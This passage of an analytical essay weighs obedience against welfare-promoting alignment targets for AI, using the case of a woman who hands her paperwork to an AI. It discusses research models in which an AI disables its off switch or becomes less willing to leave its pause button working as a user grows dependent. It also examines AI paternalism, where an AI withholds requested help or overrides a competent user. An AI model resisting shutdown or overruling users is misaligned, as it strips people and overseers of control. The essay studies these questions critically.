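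The angry email is an easy example because the sender can reconsider in a minute and loses little by waiting. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so don't teach a model or a reader what to do in hard cases. The woman's case would be more instructive because the harm builds slowly and every reminder takes away some of the peace she hoped for.

The October rewrite also removed the separate sections for directives such as "love humanity" and "be curious", which Laukkonen and colleagues note were included in a December 2025 update. OpenAI described the removal as part of retiring style guidance, but Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity is not a style. The value of care remains. Newsroom America describes it as attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following social and professional norms, and doing reliable work, all of which a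 model could do without affection for people.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions give no guidance. In Gabriel's terms, OpenAI has moved from instructions towards intentions but stopped well short of interests. Both companies admit that their models may not behave as these documents describe.

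### Big decisions, and attempts to measure support for agency

OpenAI has endorsed one mild kind of withholding. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), it said that if someone asks whether to break up with a boyfriend, ChatGPT should help the person think the decision through, by asking questions and weighing pros and cons, rather than give an answer.

Someone who has thought about it for months and wants a straight opinion gets less than she asked for. But a chatbot has heard one side of the story and knows little about the relationship, which is a reason to hold back that has nothing to do with keeping her competent. That reason would also apply to part of the woman's paperwork. How much risk to take with her pension depends on how she would feel about a loss, so the AI may have to ask her, but it can complete her tax return without knowing that.

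*HumanAgencyBench*, a 2025 test, turns similar ideas into scores on six dimensions: asking clarifying questions, avoiding value manipulation, correcting misinformation, deferring important decisions to the user, encouraging learning, and maintaining social boundaries. Language models help write the test questions and mark the replies, deducting points for listed faults such as finishing a learner's task.

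The assistants tested gave low to moderate support for human agency, with large differences between developers and between dimensions. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall, but were the worst at avoiding value manipulation. More capable models were not consistently more supportive.

Developers have since replaced those models, so the rankings are out of date. The more lasting problem is that the overall score combines respect for a user's right to make important decisions with encouragement of the learning that helps them decide well, and these can conflict. An assistant that coached the woman against her wishes could gain points for learning by overriding a decision that was hers.

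OpenAI released a newer set of tests with its March 2026 post that check models against as many statements in the Model Spec as possible. OpenAI reports broad improvement over time, though a small part of that improvement comes from judging older models by newer rules. An assistant that simply completed the woman's tax return would follow the Model Spec but lose points on *HumanAgencyBench*. A developer that trains its models to do well on one of these tests is in effect choosing an alignment target. Neither test follows real users to see whether they keep their capacities.

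### Whether an AI should be like a mother

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton suggested building AI systems with something like maternal instincts, so that they would still care about people once they were much more intelligent than us. This alignment target sounds very different from a chain of command. He said that a mother and her baby are the only model we have of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one.

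Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that Hinton was proposing a simplified version of what LeCun had been saying for years. He wants to build AI systems that can only pursue objectives people give them, subject to guardrails. He named submission to humans and empathy as built-in objectives, along with many simpler rules such as not running people over.

Hinton's concern is human survival, but his comparison to a mother and baby has awkward implications for everyday help. A baby controls its mother only in the sense that she can't ignore its crying. She still decides what it needs. Good mothers also withhold help on purpose, as when a seven-year-old wants his shoes tied and his mother tells him to try it himself, because she is responsible for helping him grow up. An AI that had these instincts but couldn't recognize when someone had grown up would treat a competent fifty-year-old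 woman as though she were still being raised.

Hinton could reply that mothers treat their grown-up children differently, and that an AI could learn to do the same. That seems right, but then the maternal instinct explains only why the AI wants to help her. The AI would need something else, such as respect for adults, to judge when to do as she says.

LeCun's two main objectives, submission and empathy, may conflict in the woman's case. Submission requires the AI to do the accounts as she asks, but empathy might make it hesitate if it expects her to be sorry later. LeCun can't be expected to resolve this in a social media post, but anyone who built such a system would have to rank the two objectives.

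Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has also worked on AI safety at OpenAI, makes a fuller case for obedience. In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025), he argues that alignment is about robust and reasonable compliance, not about loving humanity. He is wary of deriving every decision from one or two grand principles, and points out that countries and companies rely instead on long, detailed bodies of laws and rules. He returns to the theme in *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025).

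An AI of the kind Barak wants would pay the woman's bills within whatever rules applied, rather than reason from its love for her that she needed budgeting practice. She could predict what it would do, and she would be protected if it was wrong about her welfare. But it would also follow her instructions when it did know better, as formal models of obedience show.

### The case against obedience

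The best objection to obedience is that it may let someone's capacities erode one request at a time. For example, a woman might ask her AI to pay the gas bill in January and renew her car insurance in March. By summer, she might have stopped opening letters because the AI reads them. None of these requests is worth refusing, and she never asks to become unable to run her finances. But an AI that judges each instruction separately will never consider their combined effect.

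This is a serious problem for an AI that follows instructions literally, but less so for one that tries to understand what its user intends. Such an AI can tell her that she has not made a financial decision since March and ask whether she is happy with that. OpenAI's current rules seem to allow this, since they let a model raise consequences that a user has overlooked.

Reminders may not change anything, and after some years the service will have helped shape the person answering them. Even so, if she gets a clear reminder every year and says to carry on each time, she has chosen the erosion of her abilities about as freely as people choose most things about their later lives. The objection is stronger for ordinary users who never get a forecast, but even for them it mostly shows that the AI should tell them what is happening.

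In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen and colleagues, who include people at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, question whether the ideal agent is one that causes no observable harm and acts only on instructions. A doctor promotes health as well as following the patient's instructions, and people hire lawyers for their judgement. They also point out that preferences and well-being often diverge, since people may prefer flattery to truth, or a quick answer to understanding. They want models to learn when to disagree, when to defer and when to step back.

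They also want models to resist users' short-term preferences, where needed, if these conflict with long-term goals the users have *stated*. But the only long-term goal the woman has stated is to be rid of paperwork, and her request serves it. The comparisons with doctors and lawyers don't justify overruling her either, because the client keeps the ultimate choice in the relationship Laukkonen and colleagues have in mind, which they call "scaffolded autonomy".

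Her arrangement would do less well on another of their proposed measurements, long-term studies of whether an AI acts as a scaffold for growth or a crutch that creates dependency. They suggest that success could mean the AI helps someone complete a task while building that person's skills to eventually do it alone, or to monitor and control it at an expert level. By that standard, an AI that kept her accounts perfectly for ten years without teaching her to do or oversee the work would have failed. A developer who trained an AI on this measurement might well get one that kept trying to teach her accounting while it prepared her tax return.

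Another suggestion is to track people's sense of autonomy, competence and relatedness as early signs of later well-being. A woman who has escaped a job she hated might score well on autonomy and badly on competence, and these measures don't show which should count for more.

### The case against a welfare target

This illustrates the main objection to welfare targets, which is that they need a theory of what is good for people, and people disagree about that. The four families of theories give different answers even about one woman's paperwork. A company with hundreds of millions of users would have to pick one answer for all of them or let the model pick one for each user.

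Laukkonen and colleagues largely accept this. They write that any framework that treats what is good for people as settled will quickly become oppressive, and that a system can become paternalistic if it hides its values and presents its nudges as kindness. They list as open questions when an AI may resist someone's stated preferences for their longer-term flourishing, and who has the standing to define flourishing.

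Obedience isn't neutral either, because it favours the right to decide over the ability to decide well. But obedience requires people to agree on less. Two people who disagree about whether financial independence is part of a good life can still agree that the woman should decide how to live her own.

Laukkonen and colleagues propose letting users and communities choose what their systems pursue, including systems that just follow instructions. This answers much of the charge of paternalism, but it also removes most of the disagreement with Barak about this case, because once the woman chooses an assistant that does her bills, both kinds of AI do them.

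The two targets could still lead to different behavior when a user hasn't said what kind of help they want, such as someone who pastes in a tax form and types "do this". An obedient AI would fill it in. An AI built to promote flourishing might fill it in and add two lines explaining how it worked out the largest figure, which the user could read, ignore or tell it to leave out next time.

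## Formal models of when to override a request

An obedient AI and one built to promote welfare disagree about the woman's paperwork partly because they weigh the same benefits and drawbacks differently. Formal models represent those with numbers or symbols, which makes it easier to see what the answer depends on.

### A cost rule

In an illustration with invented figures, the woman needs *c* = 40 hours of practice a year to stay competent with money. Each year she has a probability *p* = 0.05 of needing the skill, perhaps because the AI service has closed or has made a mistake that only she could catch. If she needs the skill and no longer has it, she loses the equivalent of *L* hours. An AI that cares only about her welfare should withhold help when her expected loss exceeds the hours of practice, that is, when *pL* > *c*.

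If *L* is 600, the expected loss is 30 hours a year, and the AI should do the paperwork. If *L* is 1,000, the expected loss is 50 hours, and it should withhold help. But this gives no weight to her request. Suppose overriding it counts as losing another 20 hours a year. Withholding help at *L* = 1,000 then counts as a loss of 60 hours to save 50, so the AI should do the paperwork. It should withhold help only if *L* is above 1,200.

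Nobody knows how to measure those 20 hours, and they may be the wrong kind of thing to measure. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026), a paper on welfare economics, allows that autonomy can be counted as one more part of a person's welfare if it is only something she prefers, and if her preferences are stable, informed and free from manipulation. But it argues that autonomy is also a condition under which people form, express and delegate their preferences. Mill would object more simply that if the decision belongs to her, even a very large *L* doesn't entitle the AI to make it, so no number of hours is the right weight to give to overriding her.

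The AI could also be wrong about *L*. If its estimate of 1,000 hours could be off by 50% in either direction, *pL* could be anywhere from 25 to 75 hours. Whether or not the AI counts the 20 hours, the bottom of that range favours helping and the top favours withholding, so the range doesn't determine which it should do. The AI could act on the midpoint, but it would then be overruling her based on a guess about how its own errors are distributed.

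The rule also assumes that a refusal makes her practise, which the trials don't show. Suppose she practises with probability *q* and otherwise finds another AI. Even at the top of the range, where practice saves her a net 35 hours, *q* has to be above 57 per cent to justify overriding her, if the override counts as a loss of 20 hours. At *L* = 1,000, where practice saves her a net 10 hours, no value of *q* is high enough.

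### When inferring preferences beats obedience

A real AI has to infer what matters to someone largely from what she tells it to do. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models this as a repeated interaction in which a human gives a robot an order and the robot decides whether to obey. Both aim to maximize the human's reward, which is a weighted sum of the features of the robot's action. Only the human knows the weights, so the robot has to infer them from her orders. She sometimes gives the wrong order, though less often when the mistake would lose her more reward.

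An obedient robot follows every order, while an inferring robot estimates the human's preferences from all her orders so far and does what that estimate implies is best for her, even if she has just ordered something else. Milli and colleagues proved that the best inferring robot, given a correct model of the human, does at least as well on average as the obedient one in every round. It obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational, meaning that she always gives the order that is best for her.

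A robot that infers what a person wants does better than one that simply obeys, because any single order may be a mistake and the robot can learn what she cares about from a long series of them. Suppose a woman has renewed her home insurance every year, then cancels it one evening while clearing out old subscriptions. An AI that has learned from her history has good reason to delay the cancellation. The more mistakes she makes, the more the AI can eventually gain by disobeying, although her mistakes also slow its learning.

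This can justify at most weak paternalism, which corrects people's means and leaves their ends alone, because the inferring robot does better by serving preferences the human already has. The woman's request to be rid of paperwork isn't a mistake. If she repeats it every month for five years, an inferring AI should become nearly certain that she means it, and then it will do her tax return as the obedient one does.

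The result can also reverse if the robot's model leaves out some of the features the human cares about. In Milli and colleagues' simulations with ten possible actions, a robot with such a model disobeyed too often and could serve the human worse than one that always obeyed. An AI might make this mistake about the woman if its model included money, free time and skill, but left out the relief of not having to think about money. It could then take some of her sensible orders for errors.

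Extra features do much less harm. A robot whose model includes things the human doesn't care about is more obedient than it needs to be, but it still does better than the obedient robot and eventually learns to do as well as possible. A designer who isn't sure whether people value being left alone should therefore include that preference in the model.

Milli and colleagues also propose a safeguard. The robot obeys the first ten orders while checking whether its own method of inference would have led it to follow them. If it would have rejected more than a few, it is probably missing something, so it keeps obeying. They conclude that robots should one day decide intelligently when to obey, but for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience. Today's AI systems have far more information about people than these simulated robots had, but nobody can yet list everything a person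 cares about, so the advice still seems sound.

The model assumes answers to two moral questions. It defines the person's good by her own weights, which excludes the view that competence is good for her whether she wants it or not. It also keeps those weights fixed, so the AI can't change what she wants by serving her.

The version that Milli and colleagues analyse also makes the awkward factual assumption that nothing the robot does in one round affects the next, so doing her taxes this year can't make her worse at them next year. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model how earlier delegation affects later skill, and find that small differences in initial skill or reliance can determine whether someone ends up with lasting skill or very little. *Proximal State Nudging* (2026) offers a way to design assistance that accounts for its effect on the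 user's skill. Its examples include performance driving and surgical training, where, unlike in the woman's case, skill is itself the goal.

### Uncertainty as a reason to defer

An AI that isn't sure what is good for someone has a reason to let her decide. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can take an action at once, propose it and let a human allow or stop it, or switch itself off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it doesn't know whether the action is good for her. If she is rational, she will allow the action only when it is good for her, so proposing it is never worse than the other options. Proposing is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her.

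The uncertain case under the cost rule fits this game if the action is withholding help. If *pL* is equally likely to be 25 or 75 hours, and we leave out the 20 hours for overriding her, withholding help either loses her a net 15 hours a year or saves her 35.

| What the AI does | Net hours saved if *pL* = 25 | Net hours saved if *pL* = 75 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholds on its own judgement | −15 | 35 | 10 |
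| Does the paperwork | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Proposes withholding and accepts her answer | 0 | 35 | 17.5 |

Asking her leaves her 7.5 hours a year better off than deciding for her, if she knows which situation she is in. If she judges it correctly less than 70 per cent of the time, the AI does better on these figures by withholding without asking. But if the calculation includes the 20 hours, withholding without her agreement leaves her 10 hours worse off on average, and asking is the best option even if she is only guessing.

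So the reason to defer depends on how unsure the AI is and how well the person chooses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. An AI that is certain what is good for someone has reason to defer only if she never makes mistakes. As the woman loses her grasp of her finances, her answers about them become less reliable, and the AI has less reason to listen to her. A period of happy reliance could therefore have the uncomfortable effect of making the AI more willing to overrule her.

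Designers can't solve this by making the AI permanently unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that too much uncertainty makes a robot ineffective, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

They also note that in their game the human's choice is the AI's only source of information about what is good for her. An AI with other sources might avoid her veto until it had consulted those sources. An AI that can read ten years of her bank statements may expect to learn little more by asking her.

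*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the game to cases where each side sees only part of the situation. A rational AI may then disable its off switch even when the human is perfectly rational. It always defers to a human who knows more than it does and never to one who knows less. The woman and her AI don't quite fit either case, because the AI can better predict what will happen to her skills, while she knows better what a free evening is worth to her. The AI can tell her its prediction in a minute, but she would find it much harder to convey what her evenings are like. This is a good reason for the AI to warn her and then accept her answer.

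In both games, the AI defers to her only because her choice is useful evidence, so neither game includes a right to decide that doesn't depend on deciding well.

### Empowerment

Another approach is to measure what a person can bring about, without guessing what she wants. *Empowerment* is the maximum mutual information between a person's actions and later states of the world. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing tells you about another. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) gives the original version, which Klyubin and colleagues proposed in 2005:

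*E* = max I(*A*₁, …, *A*ₙ ; *O*ₙ)

Here *A*₁ to *A*ₙ are a series of actions, *O*ₙ is what the person observes straight after them, and the maximum is over all the ways she might choose her actions. If the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the base-two logarithm of the number of different results she can choose between. Four possible results give 2 bits, and sixteen give 4 bits.

Suppose the woman has 4 bits of empowerment over her finances while the AI helps her. If that help later fails, she will have lost the skill and have only 1 bit. If the AI withholds help, she stays in practice and has 2 bits. With a 5 per cent chance of failure, helping gives her an average of 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 1 = 3.85 bits, compared with 2 for withholding. By this average, the AI should help unless the chance of failure is above two-thirds. But an AI that considers only the worst case compares 1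 bit with 2 and withholds help.

The definition of empowerment doesn't specify which comparison to use, so a designer who picks one is deciding how much risk the woman should take with her own life. The worst-case rule is hard to accept as a general policy because it would also require her to grow her own vegetables in case the shops close.

Empowerment also ignores what people might want to do. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows that an assistant maximising empowerment can prefer to give someone influence over things that don't matter for any of her possible goals, even when it could have let her achieve all of them. For example, an AI could give the woman 16 bits of empowerment by offering 65,536 colour schemes for her tax folder. In the paper's simulations, empowerment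 and measures based on goals were correlated, but they agreed on the best situation only about half the time. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) reports that an assistant can also raise one person's empowerment while reducing a bystander's.

A version for writing assistants comes closer to what the woman needs. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), the assistant learns, roughly, to write the parts where the human's own words would have little influence on what happens next. It uses a language model to estimate how predictable her next words are. Such an assistant might fill in her address and national insurance number, then stop at the question of how much to pay into her pension. That fits the view that losing the ability to make decisions matters more than losing the ability to fill in forms. But the assistant would leave the pension decision to her even if she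 wanted the AI to make it. The method also measures how much her next words matter, not whether she will still understand pensions in ten years.

### Long-term human power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, replace influence with the ability to achieve goals, and look further ahead. Their objective has four steps:

1. List a wide range of goals that a person might have, each described as a set of outcomes she might want.
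2. For each goal, estimate the probability that she would achieve it if she tried, allowing for her habits, her mistakes and what the AI will do.
3. Square these probabilities, add them up and take the base-two logarithm. The result is her power in bits.
4. Combine the power of everyone affected, giving more weight to those who have least, and add up the result over time, giving somewhat less weight to the future.

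The AI then favours actions that increase this total, but does not always pick the highest-scoring one. Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to outcomes a person can reliably bring about. Someone who can choose for certain between two outcomes has 1 bit of power, while someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has 0 bits.

The AI never tries to learn what the person wants, but it would still follow most orders, because people who can get things by asking can achieve more goals. It may ask for confirmation in case an order was a mistake, but it eventually obeys, since otherwise asking would get the person nothing. In the 2025 paper's example of a person who makes mistakes 10 per cent of the time, the AI asks for confirmation twice before acting. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) revises the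 calculation, and the AI asks once.

The woman can therefore expect the AI to check that she meant her request and then do the paperwork. One of the 2025 examples might suggest otherwise. In it, an AI would give someone a pill that causes a permanent coma only if the person was extremely unlikely to take it, which in the worked figures means a chance below one in a million at each step. An AI with this objective will withhold something that destroys a person's future power, however much she wants it.

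But handing over one's accounts differs from taking the pill, because the woman can achieve more than before as long as the AI works, while someone in a coma can achieve almost nothing. Heitzig and Potham count the goals she can achieve *with* the AI's help, so her power can rise while her skill declines. They think such an AI would tend to teach people useful skills, but they offer this as an intuition and say that making it reduce dependency would take an extra adjustment. The designer could make the AI assume that at any step it may stop working, or even start working against people, and only then would her lost skill reliably count as a loss.

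With that adjustment, the answer depends on how often the AI expects to fail. If the earlier toy case is treated as a single choice, with the parameter values from the 2025 simulation, helping scores higher on the objective unless the chance of failure is above about 41 per cent. This limit is more cautious than the 67 per cent under the plain average, but at a 5 per cent chance of failure the AI still does her paperwork.

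The result changes if the AI could fail permanently in any year and she can neither relearn the skill nor replace the service. With a 5 per cent chance of failure each year and the simulation's discount factor of 0.99, about 83 per cent of the weighted future comes after the failure. The AI should then withhold help, even on the plain average. In real life she could probably find another service within a week, so this version seems much too pessimistic. With the same 5 per cent chance, the model can favour either helping or withholding, depending on what the designer assumes happens after a failure.

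The objective also gives an AI a reason to make itself hard to switch off when a person depends on it. In a 2026 example, a person has a power of 100 with the robot's help and 90 without it. The robot leaves its pause button working if the chance that she will press it at each step is below about 1 in 11. By the same equations, if her power without the robot is only 50, that chance must be below about 1 in 100. So if the woman's skills decline, an AI like this might become less willing to let her pause it. That would be worse than refusing to do her tax return, because her freedom to dismiss the AI is the main reason relying on it is unlike slavery.

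Heitzig and Potham mention one remedy, which is to use their measure only as a limit. The AI would assist its user as usual, but could not take actions it expected to reduce human power in the long run. It would then have no general goal of making the user more capable, though the limit would still depend on the assumed rate of failure.

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge some of their moral choices by calling several settings "normative parameters", including how much the AI discounts a person's later years and how strongly it prefers reliable options. A less obvious choice is to count possible goals without considering which ones the person has. The woman's wish never to see another bank letter then counts no more than becoming a bookkeeper, which she has never wanted to do. This assumes that an ability is good for her even if she will never want to use it, which is much of what she and a defender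 of withholding disagree about.

Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the AI gradually learns which goals a person is likely to have and gives those goals more weight. The faster it learns, the more it behaves like an ordinary assistant, and the sooner it would stop trying to keep the woman ready for a career in bookkeeping.

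## Asking in advance to be refused later

An AI has less need to guess at a person's goals if she tells it in advance which of her later requests to refuse. Suppose instead that the woman in the case is glad to leave the forms to the AI but wants to stay able to plan a budget. She expects that by March she will be tired and will tell it to do the budget too, so in January she asks it to refuse when she does. This *advance instruction* seems to remove the conflict between keeping her capable and doing what she asks, because an AI that refuses in March is following the instruction she gave in January.

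The best-known advance instruction is in the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens and survive, though their song lured sailors to shipwreck. *Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care* (Standing and Lawlor, 2019) recounts that he ordered his crew to block their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, and that nobody untied him when he heard the song and struggled to get free. Psychiatrists now use his name for agreements in which a patient with a recurring illness consents in advance to treatment she expects to refuse when the illness returns.

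At the mast, Ulysses wants to go to the Sirens, but he may also want that desire to fail. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the standard account of this kind of divided will in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Sider's *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* defines a first-order desire as a desire to do a certain thing, and a second-order desire as a desire to have a first-order desire. A *second-order volition* is a desire for a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act.

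Frankfurt's unwilling addict craves a drug but wants not to act on the craving. Lecture notes from Pomona College quote Frankfurt as saying that such a person may say he takes the drug because of "a force other than his own". Frankfurt contrasts him with a *wanton*, who can have conflicting desires but doesn't care which one he acts on.

If the woman in March is like the unwilling addict, she wants the evening off but also wants not to give in, and an AI that refuses is on her side. But she may have changed her mind since January and now want to act on her wish for a free evening. In that case she isn't divided, and the AI is just disobeying her. She would type "just do it" either way, so the AI can't tell from that message which is true. Frankfurt's distinction is between desires a person has at the same time, whereas the AI has to choose between the instructions she gave in January and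 in March.

### Which of her instructions counts

In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) says he often asks his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. The simplest answer is the one speaking now, and doctors mostly work that way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, medical ethicists broadly agree that doctors must defer to patients who have the mental capacity to decide. Advance instructions are for patients who have lost that capacity.

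Lundahl, Helgesson and Juth (2020), in *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder*, defend this answer for patients who ask a hospital to detain them because they fear their own impulses. They grant that such a patient has chosen the paternalism herself, but argue that enforcing the agreement still overrides a competent person who has changed her mind and risks making her "a prisoner of her previous self".

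Lundahl and colleagues also object that a patient may not learn to cope if a hospital takes over her decisions. That is a reason to refuse the woman, since she would lose practice if the AI did the budget. But they think an uncertain benefit can't justify overriding a competent person, and it is still uncertain whether refusing to help adults keeps them capable.

If the later instruction always takes priority, though, advance instructions are useless, and some people will be worse off. Futility Closet's *The Ulysses Contract* (2014) retells the case of J.S., a psychiatric patient who agreed to try an experimental drug. He had to stop his usual medication first, and without it he became psychotic and refused the new drug. The research unit's lawyer decided that his earlier consent did not override this refusal, so he lost his place in the study. Once he was back on his old medication, he begged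 for another chance.

Contract law gives more weight to the earlier instruction. Courts enforce promises that people have come to regret, though *Binding Future Selves* (2014) notes that courts have hesitated to do so in some matters of great personal significance. But a contract usually protects someone else who was counting on the promise. If the AI releases the woman from her promise, the only person it might let down is the woman herself.

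The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not Gerald Dworkin, who defined paternalism) argued that some people with dementia should be treated according to their earlier wishes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he meant only people who have lost the capacity for autonomy altogether, not those who merely can't make complex decisions. A tired woman is far from losing that capacity. Shiffrin goes further and would protect the present choices even of people with dementia, as long as they can still exercise their will.

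Many people whom such agreements would bind think their earlier wishes should prevail. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed comments from 565 people with the illness, mostly in the UK. Of these, 82 per cent endorsed directives that would overrule their later refusals, and most of them explained that their thinking becomes distorted when they are unwell. Among the 65 who rejected the idea, 26 said that their thinking when unwell was still valid. Only about 6 per cent of the people who received the survey completed it, so the true level of support may differ. The woman can't give the majority's reason, because her dislike of budgets is not an illness.

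Another answer is to trust whichever self was better placed to decide. Standing and Lawlor argue that competence comes in degrees, so a patient may pass the usual test and still be less competent than when she signed the agreement. They think even Ulysses might pass while listening to the Sirens, because he could explain that everyone who has tried to reach them has died on the rocks, and that he can think of no better death. They would either compare his competence at the two times or require more than the usual level of competence before he could undo a careful agreement.

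This doesn't clearly favour either of the woman's instructions. In January she was rested and thinking about the next ten years. By March she had done two budgets, and knew how long they took and whether she was learning anything. People usually know more later, so an AI that always followed the better-informed instruction would often have to do the budget.

What she still cares about seems to matter more than when she was best informed. *Binding the Self* (2023) proposes that an earlier instruction has authority only to the extent that it expresses the values she still holds better than her later instruction does. This is close to Anthropic's test of what a person would endorse on reflection, and it seems the right standard. If she no longer cares about budgeting, what she said in January shouldn't bind her.

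Lundahl and colleagues doubt that anyone can reliably tell which of two conflicting desires is authentic. They suspect that people call a desire inauthentic because they dislike its results, so that "the tail of consequence wags the dog of authenticity". An AI trained to value competence could easily make the same mistake, treating a woman's wish for a free evening as inauthentic because granting it wouldn't build her skills.

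Standing and Lawlor look instead at how people change their minds. They imagine a patient, Jack, making an appointment to cancel his agreement, and contrast this with him telling a psychiatrist after his arrest that he no longer needs his medication. Drawing on Spellecy's *Reviving Ulysses contracts* (2003), they count a change of mind as genuine if the person has rationally reconsidered the plan.

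An AI would find that hard to judge, but it can offer the equivalent of an appointment. It could let the woman cancel at any time, with the cancellation taking effect a week later. In Standing and Lawlor's version of the Ulysses story, a crew of soft paternalists similarly tells him he can return to the Sirens once he is out of earshot. If she still wants to cancel after the mood has passed, the AI follows her later instruction, and her earlier one has only delayed it. A week's delay seems about as much authority as she should have in January over what she does in March.

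### Study modes

AI companies already offer something that looks like an advance instruction. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) describes a ChatGPT setting that responds to problems with questions, hints and quizzes instead of giving the answer outright. BGR's *ChatGPT's Study Mode Only Works If You Stop Cheating* similarly describes Claude's Learning Mode as guiding students towards an answer without simply doing the work.

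Axios' *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers* (2025) reports that when students ask study mode for the answer, it reminds them that working it out is a better way to learn. But students can turn the mode off in the middle of the conversation, just when they are tempted to get the answer. By contrast, *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that patients cannot revoke psychiatric self-binding directives in the circumstances the directives were written for.

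So study mode is closer to a default than to a binding commitment. It may still help students who only need a reminder, and it avoids the problem of enforcing an old instruction against a new one. OpenAI quotes students who liked it in early testing, but gives no figures for how many people use it or how often they switch it off. The second figure would be especially useful because it would show how often students abandon the plan when the work gets hard.

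### How many people bind themselves

*Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) tested a commitment that people couldn't simply switch off. In a field trial with 2,000 smokers in the southern Philippines, a bank offered some of them, chosen at random, a savings account that allowed no withdrawals for six months. They then took a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got their money back, and the bank gave the others' money to charity.

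Only 83 (11 per cent) of the 781 smokers who received the offer signed up, although nearly three-quarters had said they wanted to stop smoking at some point in their lives. Convenience seems to have mattered, since about 12 per cent signed up when the bank offered to collect their deposits every week, compared with 4 per cent when they had to take the money to a branch.

Six months after the contracts ended, the bank gave everyone it could find a surprise test with no deposit at stake. Smokers who had been offered the contract were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than a comparison group that had received neither the offer nor the trial's other treatment, a set of graphic warning cards. The range partly reflects different assumptions about people who didn't take the test. The effect is large for a cheap programme, given that only about 9 to 15 per cent of the comparison group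 had quit. Yet two-thirds of the people who signed failed to quit by the six-month deadline and lost their deposits.

It is less clear that the binding itself made the difference. In the largest wave of the trial, 24 per cent of the signers who took the later test passed it, compared with 18 per cent of those who turned the contract down and 14 per cent of the comparison group. Because few people signed, most of the gap between smokers who got the offer and those who didn't came from people who never signed. Giné and colleagues suggest that knowing about the contract may have made quitting seem more desirable or feasible, but chance could also explain the gap. If the offer helped, an AI might do some good just by asking people whether they want it to hold them to anything.

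Uptake was much higher in an experiment cited by Giné and colleagues, in which 37 of 51 MBA students chose binding deadlines for their coursework. But those students had a course to finish, and someone whose assistant asks if she wants it to refuse to help with her budgets is probably more like a smoker stopped in the street by a bank employee. Dutch law has allowed psychiatric patients to make self-binding directives since 2008, but *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* reports that very few complete one. The 82 per cent support in the bipolar survey is therefore a poor guide to how many would sign.

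### A one-year instruction

For the woman who wants to stay able to budget, the instruction might read:

> Until 31 December, don't write my monthly budget or decide how much I pay into my pension. Remind me why I asked for this, and explain anything I don't follow. Do all my other paperwork as usual. If I cancel, wait seven days and then do what I ask. If a payment is due sooner, or I tell you I'm ill or in trouble, help me at once. In December, ask whether I want another year.

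The arrangement binds her on only two tasks, both of which involve making decisions rather than filling in forms. A late household budget, unlike a late tax return, rarely does much harm, so a refusal can do little damage. The arrangement ends automatically after a year, which gives her twelve budgets to practise on.

Standing and Lawlor would let patients bind themselves only if they have relapsed before, and only to a treatment they have already found effective. By the same reasoning, the woman should first do two or three budgets with the AI's hints, so that she knows what she is agreeing to. If she has never neglected a budget, she may not need the instruction at all.

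A seven-day wait gives a bad evening time to pass without holding her for long if she has really changed her mind. She needn't give a reason or get anyone's approval, and the release should be automatic. Making her confirm the cancellation after a week would prevent more cancellations made in a passing mood, but it would also keep binding people who forgot to reply.

The emergency exception follows a suggestion by the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser, which Standing and Lawlor adopt. The person lists in advance the circumstances in which others should override the agreement. For example, a patient might say how much physical restraint she would accept, and others would override the agreement if enforcing it took more. The woman could set a limit of three refusals, after which the instruction lapses. The AI should also take her word when she says she is in trouble. She could occasionally lie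 to get out of a budget, but that would be much better than having an assistant that asked her to prove a bereavement.

In December the AI should tell her how many budgets she did herself and how often she asked it to do one for her. If she doesn't reply, the instruction should lapse, because automatic renewal could leave her bound by something she no longer remembers choosing. Standing and Lawlor also insist that patients start these agreements themselves, free from pressure. An AI can mention the option, but raising it every month would pressure her to accept. Probably few people will take it up, and those who do can still use another chatbot when the AI refuses.

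### People who never asked

None of this gives an AI authority over the woman in the original case. She has said that she doesn't want to learn, and she has never asked the AI to refuse her anything, so it has no earlier instruction to enforce and lacks the consent needed for what Laukkonen and colleagues call consented guidance. Assuming that she would have signed if she had been wiser would again rely on hypothetical agreement. Most of the smokers who turned down the contract had said they wanted to quit. If people often decline to bind themselves to goals they have, an AI can't assume that she would bind herself to a goal she doesn't have.

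She also differs from Frankfurt's addict, who has a desire he wishes he didn't have. She wants to be rid of the paperwork and is content to want that.

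## What public bodies may require when others depend on people's competence

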